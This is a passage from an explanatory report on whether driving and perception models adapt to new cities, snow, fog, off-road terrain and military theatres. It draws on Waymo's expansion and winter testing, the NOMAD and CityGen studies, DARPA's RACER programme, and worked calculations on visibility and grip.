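Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, with the share of runs in which the car left it falling from 36.0% to 0.9%. The same amount of self-play on Boston's roads helped much less, so the local map mattered as well as the extra practice. Adding the 3,200 recorded scenes to self-play in Singapore brought only a modest further gain.

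These figures do not show that NOMAD drives better than people, because human drivers' own actions, rounded to the steps the simulator allows, reached the destination in only 88% of runs. In the main tests, NOMAD also controlled every moving vehicle, so its copies could have relied on a convention of their own, as in the Tartu experiments. The simulator supplies exact positions instead of camera images and greatly simplifies the car's motion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a map leaves out local driving culture, and do not claim the policy is ready for real roads.

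### Synthetic pictures of the new city

NOMAD's simulator does not include what Singapore looks like. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addressed appearance when transferring models from Singapore to Boston. An image generator receives the lane lines and object positions from a labelled Singapore scene, along with a description of Boston's appearance drawn from unlabelled video. It produces a picture with Singapore's layout and Boston's buildings, plants and light. The objects stay in place, so the original labels remain valid for the new images.

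| Test in Boston | Singapore data only | With CityGen | Data from both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (average precision) | 10.2% | 13.1% | 16.5% |
| Overhead map (overlap with the true map) | 43.5% | 50.8% | 76.0% |
| Path error | 1.05 m | 0.98 m | 0.87 m |
| Collision rate | 0.44% | 0.35% | 0.37% |

CityGen closed nearly half the gap in detection but less than a quarter of the gap in mapping. The weak mapping result makes sense, because the synthetic images keep Singapore's road layout and left-hand traffic. The local style seems to matter. When Qian and colleagues used descriptions of Singapore instead, detection fell to 11.2% and the path error rose to 1.17 m, worse than with no synthetic images. The right-hand column may overstate the benefit of local data. Poh and colleagues cite an overlap of about 85% between training and test locations in the standard split of nuScenes,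 the dataset used here, so a model trained on both cities could have memorized some of the streets.

A developer could try combining NOMAD, which supplies roads, with CityGen, which supplies appearance, but neither has yet been used to drive a real car in a new city.

### From six cities to fifteen

Robotaxi companies have much more driving data than these experiments used, and Waymo has expanded to new cities quickly. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024. In February 2026, Waymo said it was operating in six major cities. Quartz (2026) reported that it covered 11 by July, and Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reported that Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought the total to 14 in September. The L.A. Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reported 15 cities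 on 3 November.

Waymo's expansion to San Diego gives an idea of how long it takes to launch in a new city. The company announced on 3 November 2025 that it was starting to drive there (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*). Driverless operation began eight months later, and public rides ten months later.

Tesla has expanded more slowly than Waymo. In the second half of 2025, InsideEVs reported that Tesla operated only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with safety monitors in the cars. By October 2026 it also had a service area in Houston. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, notes that Waymo was adding about as much territory within a week as Tesla covered in Houston.

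Waymo still collects local data. It starts each deployment by mapping the city, and in Sacramento people first drove its cars to familiarize the software with the city. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* says manual driving also lets the software learn from skilled local drivers. According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company compares performance in each new city with an established baseline and refines the software where necessary. Waymo says the local differences that need such work are "becoming fewer with every city".

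According to Wang and colleagues, Wayve, a British developer of driving software, also reports that its large model can drive in new cities that resemble those in its training data, but needs local demonstrations where traffic patterns are very different.

The faster pace fits Waymo's claim, but more cars, more staff and quicker permits could also explain it. Waymo does not say how many hours of local driving each city required or how its software performed before the refinements. Its low crash rates were measured after that work, so they cannot show whether it was necessary. All 15 cities are in the United States, with similar signs and traffic on the right. London and Munich, where Waymo plans its first European services, will be harder tests, although it has some experience of left-hand traffic from test drives in Tokyo.

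### Testing whether broad training is enough

Training in more cities helps. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) describes a planner that its developers adjusted using recordings from three of the four nuPlan cities and then tested in the fourth. Although traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in the three training cities, the planner's average sideways distance from the human driver's path in Singapore fell from 8.64 to 5.60 m, which is still more than the width of a lane.

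The next time a robotaxi company opens in a new city, it could measure how much training on local driving improves its software. After mapping the city, it would run its existing software with a specialist behind the wheel and count how often that person had to intervene. It would then train two new versions and test them the same way, one trained on additional recordings from the new city and the other on the same number of additional hours from cities it already serves. The second version would show how much of the improvement came from having more data, whether or not it was local.

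All three versions would drive both on streets in the local recordings and on streets outside them. If local data helps only on the recorded streets, the model has memorized those places, whereas an equal improvement on both means it has learned something about how people drive in the city. At one intervention per 1,000 miles, 100,000 miles would produce about 100 interventions, give or take 10, which is enough to detect a 40% reduction. Driving that far on each type of street would take 100 cars about two weeks per version.

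If Waymo's claim is right, the advantage of the locally trained version should shrink with each new city. It could also shrink because the total amount of training data keeps growing. To separate the effect of more cities from that of more data, researchers could train models on the same number of hours from one, three or ten cities and test each in an eleventh, with and without local recordings in the training data. Broad training has removed the need for local driving only if the ten-city model does as well without the local recordings as with them, including in a city where people drive on the other side of the road.

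## Do models hold up in new climates, terrain and theatres?

Snow can quickly change driving conditions, even on a street where the software has driven for years. The buildings and junctions stay the same, but the sensors return different readings, the lane markings disappear and the tyres lose most of their grip. Off-road vehicles face similar changes when they move to different soil or a dustier region. Armed forces may also have to use a model in a theatre (a region where they operate) from which they have few recordings.

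### Fog, snow and dust in the sensor data

Waymo (2022) lists four ways weather affects a driverless car. Wet roads create reflections that the cameras pick up; fog, mist and rain alter the sensor data; droplets, dirt and ice foul the sensors; and wet or icy roads reduce friction.

The effect of fog is the easiest to calculate. The share of light that crosses a distance z without being scattered is

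t = e^(−βz)

and the brightness that a camera records is

I = t J + (1 − t) A

- β measures how dense the fog is, per metre.
- J is the brightness of the object in clear air.
- A is the brightness of the fog itself.

In fog where a dark object fades to 5% of its normal contrast at 100 m (a β of about 0.03), a car 50 m ahead keeps 22% of its contrast in the camera image. Lidar does worse because its light crosses the fog twice, so only 5% of the usual echo returns from that car. The echo also weakens with the square of the distance, so a lidar that can just detect a car at 200 m in clear air would detect it at only about 48 m in this fog. The fog droplets also produce their own echoes.

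Snowflakes can produce separate echoes that look like small objects. Alaska News' *Self-driving cars are coming to Alaska to practice in the snow* (2026) summarises research showing that falling snow causes both false detections and missed objects. It also cites a 2022 study in which car exhaust, condensing in cold air, appeared in lidar data as "ghost" objects. In Fairbanks, Alaska, traffic exhaust can create ice fog at about −34 °C.

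Dust scatters light much as fog does, but because vehicles raise it, it is thickest behind the vehicle ahead, where it obscures the view from the one following. Radar waves are much longer than light waves and pass through fog and dust more easily, though they give a coarser picture. This is one reason to combine radar with cameras and lidar, as Waymo does. Its newest taxi, the Ojai, also has heaters and tiny wipers to keep the sensors clean.

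### Lost information and unfamiliar information

When an object detector does worse in snow, part of the loss may be unavoidable because the sensors no longer receive enough information. The rest arises because the detector has never learned what a snowy scene looks like. More training can fix only the second part, so it helps to measure them separately:

total loss = [C(clear) − S(snow)] + [S(snow) − C(snow)]

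Suppose a detector trained only in clear weather finds 80% of cars in clear weather and 50% in snow, a loss of 30 percentage points. If the same detector trained with snow as well finds 65% in snow, the added training recovers 15 of those points. Recovering the other 15 would need better sensors or a better design. Both versions should train on the same amount of data, since the one trained with snow might otherwise do better simply because it had more data.

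A study that reports only the 30-point total leaves a developer unable to tell whether to collect more snow or buy a better lidar.

The same comparison can measure how well synthetic snow replaces real snow. If a third detector, trained with synthetic snow, finds 59% of cars in real snow, it has recovered 9 of the 15 points recovered by training with real snow, or 60%. The test has to use real snow, because a detector that scores higher on synthetic snow may only have learned patterns specific to the program that generated it.

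Fog is probably the easier of the two to imitate. A program that has the distance to every point in a clear image can apply the fog formula pixel by pixel. This works reasonably well for uniform fog in daylight, but less well at night, when headlights make parts of the fog glow and A is no longer constant.

Snow buries kerbs and signs, forms banks at the roadside and changes where people drive, because they follow the ruts left by earlier cars. Adding flakes to a recording of a clear road leaves the lane markings visible and the traffic behaving as if the road were dry. World models can redraw the whole scene, but engineers still have to set the tyres' grip separately. The nearest comparison comes from the evidence on new cities, where CityGen's synthetic pictures helped more with detecting objects than with mapping the road. Synthetic snow may well have the same weakness, because snow hides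 the road itself.

### How much grip is left

The stopping distance is v² / (2μg), as in the earlier example of asphalt and packed snow. Grip also limits the speed in a bend of radius R to √(μgR). The table applies both formulas to city driving, using typical friction values.

| Surface | Friction μ | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed in a 30 m bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.9 | 11 m | 59 km/h |
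| Packed snow | 0.3 | 33 m | 34 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 98 m | 20 km/h |

On an icy 6% downhill slope, gravity uses up more than half of the available grip, and the stopping distance from 50 km/h grows to nearly 250 m. On an icy downhill slope steeper than 10%, the car cannot stop.

Poor visibility and poor grip also compound each other. Ignoring any delay before braking, a car that can detect obstacles only 48 m ahead can stop in time from up to 60 km/h on packed snow, but from only 35 km/h on ice. The car can measure its detection range, but often has only a rough estimate of the grip. Frances Zhu, a Colorado School of Mines researcher quoted in Alaska News, calls black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors".

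Slippery roads also leave much less time to correct a mistake, according to Changing Lanes' *Automated Driving in Winter Conditions*, which draws on an interview with the Toronto roboticist Steven Waslander. A policy trained on dry roads may have learned to rely on small, late corrections that don't work on slippery ones.

### Waymo's winter method

Waymo set out its approach to snow in October 2025. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes four steps:

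1. Waymo sorts winter into distinct conditions, from a light dusting to a whiteout and from slush to icy patches, and collects driving data in them. By then its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.
2. It builds one system for all its cities. The software classifies the surface as snow, slush, ice or normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Cars also share what they learn about conditions with others in the same city.
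3. It tests the system on public roads, on closed courses where the cars lose traction on ice, and in simulation.
4. It opens a service with rules about the conditions in which the cars may operate.

The second step partly solves the problem that a cruising car cannot measure how slippery the road is. A car can detect a slippery surface by its appearance before the wheels reach it, and a car that slips can alert the next one. But neither method helps the first car to reach a patch of black ice.

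The same account mentions over 100 million driverless miles for Waymo, so even 90,000 miles in snow would be less than a thousandth of that distance. In the interview *Is Waymo ready for winter?*, Chen, an engineer whose Waymo team works on winter driving, described data scarcity as a central problem. To help with it, the team uses generative models, along with models that distinguish wet, powdery and slushy snow and feed the results back into training.

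Waymo got more practice in snow the following winter. In March 2026 it released footage of its cars on slushy streets in six places, including Philadelphia, New York, Denver and Detroit. Hunt (2026) noted that the Philadelphia street had only a light dusting and a plough had just cleared it, while conditions in the other cities were harder. In April, Waymo tested its newest system in the snow in Truckee, California, with a safety driver (KUNR, *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification*, 2026). It got less practice in Denver than it wanted because, according to Metzger, the city had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century.

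Waymo replied that this hardly mattered, because whatever one car learns benefits the whole fleet, whether the car is in a Minneapolis snowstorm or a Florida cold spell (statement quoted in Fish, 2026, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*). This is plausible for recognising snow and handling a slide, since ice has the same physics in both places. It is less convincing for the way a city clears its streets, and Waymo told Hunt that it was still learning how each city responds to snow. Local ploughing, closures and snowbanks could cause the same problem as local driving habits, which make some models plan badly in new cities.

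### Driverless in Denver, still testing in snow

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Denver on 1 September 2026. Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, averages under five, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. The opening part of Waymo's announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), does not treat winter as a separate step. The Denver service uses the Ojai, which Prentzel (2026) describes as having lidar, radar, 13 cameras and improved cleaning for snow. KSUT's *Colorado lawmakers seek new rules for driverless cars* (2026) reported that the Denver fleet had passed 100 cars by December.

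A service that carries passengers in a snowy city may not carry them when it snows. In early November, Waymo wrote that it was validating its system in snowy cities with trained people behind the wheel, and that it would limit or pause service, possibly for days, in weather beyond what it had validated. On 23 November, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the company was still testing in snow and winter conditions.

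Other northern cities were at earlier stages. In October, Waymo began testing in Detroit without anyone at the wheel and reserved the first rides for employees, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). This is evidence of driverless operation in a city that gets snow, but October is too early for a winter test. Herbert (2026) reported in *But can it swing through a coffee hut?* that the company planned to test on closed courses and record heavy snowfall in Alaska, and that its test cars were in Fairbanks by mid-November.

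Fairbanks gets about five feet of snow a winter, compared with eight in Buffalo, where Waymo tested in 2023–24. But the snow in Fairbanks stays on the ground for about half the year, and the winter solstice has less than four hours of daylight. Fairbanks is therefore a good place for long practice in snow and darkness, but a poor guide to the thaw and refreeze that a city like Denver gets between storms.

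Waymo's handling of heavy rain shows how a weather limit works in practice. After the recall over flooded roads in May, the company tightened its weather restrictions. In November, CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported that one car had blocked a flooded San Francisco intersection and another sat disabled on a flooded boulevard before Waymo suspended service. Waymo paused service before the next storm arrived. Stopping early is sensible, but it requires a forecast, which may not be available for a sudden squall or a bridge that freezes before the road does.

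### What outside experts doubt

Most of the experts who have commented think snow is a solvable problem. Waslander said in February 2026 that many winter conditions were "reasonably manageable", although no commercial automated service was operating in winter conditions or freezing rain. It is unclear whether Waymo's launch in Denver has changed that. The experts in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) also thought that more training data and time could overcome the difficulties.

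Morteza Lahijanian, who works on algorithms for autonomy at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked in the Denver Gazette (2025) how the cars' sensors would tell objects apart or read signs when snow covers everything, and whether hail might damage the sensors on the roof. A detailed map could help with a buried sign by supplying its text, but it would not help with a temporary sign or a parked car hidden under snow.

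In Denver, a Waymo drove into a farmers' market in September, when there was no snow. It had misidentified a displaced road-closure sign as the edge of the road, according to city officials quoted in Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Waymo's cars have also driven into fresh, wet asphalt. These mistakes matter for winter driving because snowbanks also shift the edge of the road on every street at once.

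Ben Bauchwitz, a scientist at the research company Charles River Analytics, told Smart Cities Dive that moving to places with very different weather would have big implications for safety and capability. Waymo's published safety record includes no driving in snow, so it cannot be used to test his claim.

Waymo's snow mileage was also far too small for crash counts to mean much. At the benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers in Waymo's cities would be in only about 0.2 such crashes over 50,000 miles. Waymo would need to drive about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below that benchmark. If 100 cars in Denver each drove 1,000 miles a week and the streets were snowy on 20 days a year, that would take nearly three winters. People probably crash more often in snow, so a fair benchmark would be higher and the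 test somewhat shorter. Testing in more cities would shorten it further.

### RACER: from a buggy to a tracked vehicle

Off-road vehicles don't rely on lane markings, but they depend even more than road vehicles on judging the ground. DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, set out to build one collection of algorithms, data and networks that could drive any suitably equipped ground vehicle across country without GPS or a mapped route. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes the programme's last tests.

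The programme used a light vehicle based on a Polaris buggy and a heavy one on the chassis of the Textron M5. The change involves more than weight. The buggy steers its front wheels, whereas the M5 runs on tracks and turns by driving one faster than the other. Without slipping, its yaw rate would be

r = (v_R − v_L) / B

where v_R and v_L are the speeds of the right and left tracks and B is the distance between them. With tracks 2 m apart running at 5 and 4 m/s, r is 0.5 rad/s. But tracks have to skid sideways in order to turn, and on some ground the vehicle may behave as if B were 3 m, which lowers r to 0.33. The terrain therefore changes the steering directly. A shared policy could command a path and leave a vehicle-specific layer to work out the track speeds, but that layer would need a new value of B whenever the soil changed.

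Soldiers used the heavy vehicle in a demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas, in October 2025, and the light ones a month later in an exercise at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, in the Californian desert. DARPA, which also held its eighth and final experiment at Fort Irwin, reports that the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention. This is good evidence that the software can run on both types of vehicle, but weaker evidence about how it handles new terrain. The two demonstrations differed in both vehicle and site, and neither site is known for snow or deep mud.

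DARPA considers the perception software the programme's main achievement. It predicts ground that the sensors cannot yet see, and is more cautious when the evidence is unclear. These predictions allow higher speeds, but they are also the part most likely to fail in a new region. A network trained on rolling grassland may predict that the ground continues beyond a crest, when in a desert the crest may be the edge of a dry riverbed. Safety then depends on whether the software detects that the terrain differs from its training data.

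RACER teams adapted to new environments by retraining their models. Stuart Young, the programme manager, said that this used to take weeks and now takes a day. That is close to TIAMAT's goal, but RACER achieved it by learning from the new environment instead of from rough simulations. DARPA's account leaves out which networks the teams retrained at each site and how much local driving they recorded first. It also leaves out speeds and intervention counts, so an outsider cannot tell how well the vehicles drove before retraining or how much they improved.

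### Military image recognition

Two old press reports describe military image recognition becoming less accurate on unfamiliar data. In 2021, Defense One reported that a US Air Force algorithm, which its users believed to be about 90% accurate, was closer to 25% accurate on different data. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that Maven, a US military system that detects objects in images, became much worse at recognising tanks when there was snow.

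Neither report describes current software, and developers have had years to add the missing conditions to their training data. The reports are still useful as history because they show two separate problems. Snow is visible, so an analyst can know to doubt the results. The Air Force's case was worse because people went on trusting an accuracy figure that no longer applied. Someone who believes a system is right nine times out of ten will check few of its answers, and if it is right only 25% of the time, most of the unchecked answers would be wrong.

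A fall that large can be detected by hand-labelling just 20 images from the new region. A model that is 90% accurate should get about 18 right, and one that is 25% accurate about 5. Random variation is only one or two images either way, so the two are almost impossible to confuse. A four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires about 85 labelled images. A fair sample is hard to obtain, because the images that are easiest for people to label are often the ones the model is most likely to get right.

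### Who holds the figures

Much of the missing evidence probably already exists. Waymo knows how often its specialists took over in snow, and DARPA's teams know how their vehicles drove before and after retraining. Armed forces can compare a model's results by season and region, although they have good reasons to keep the details secret.

Under EU rules, approval of an automated vehicle covers the weather in which it may drive, and the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state when it reaches those limits, The Next Web explains. Colorado requires much less. Waymo ticked a box certifying that its technology was safe, and Denver has no power to require data from the company, city officials told the council. State lawmakers are preparing new rules, chiefly on traffic tickets, safety and access for disabled passengers, and could also require companies to report on winter driving.

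The most useful data Waymo could publish would be miles and interventions sorted by road surface and by whether snow was falling, with driverless miles kept separate from those with a specialist aboard. The data should also include the hours when Waymo paused service. A company that stops whenever the weather gets difficult can report an excellent crash rate "in snow" that covers only light flurries on ploughed roads, and without a record of the pauses, readers couldn't tell whether the vehicles had driven in real storms.

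DARPA could publish how the same vehicle performed on the same course at each site before and after the day of retraining. For military image recognition, an independent evaluator could publish only the change in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, averaged over many kinds of object, and the accuracy the developers had predicted. These figures would reveal little about any one system but would show whether the people relying on these models now know when their accuracy has fallen.
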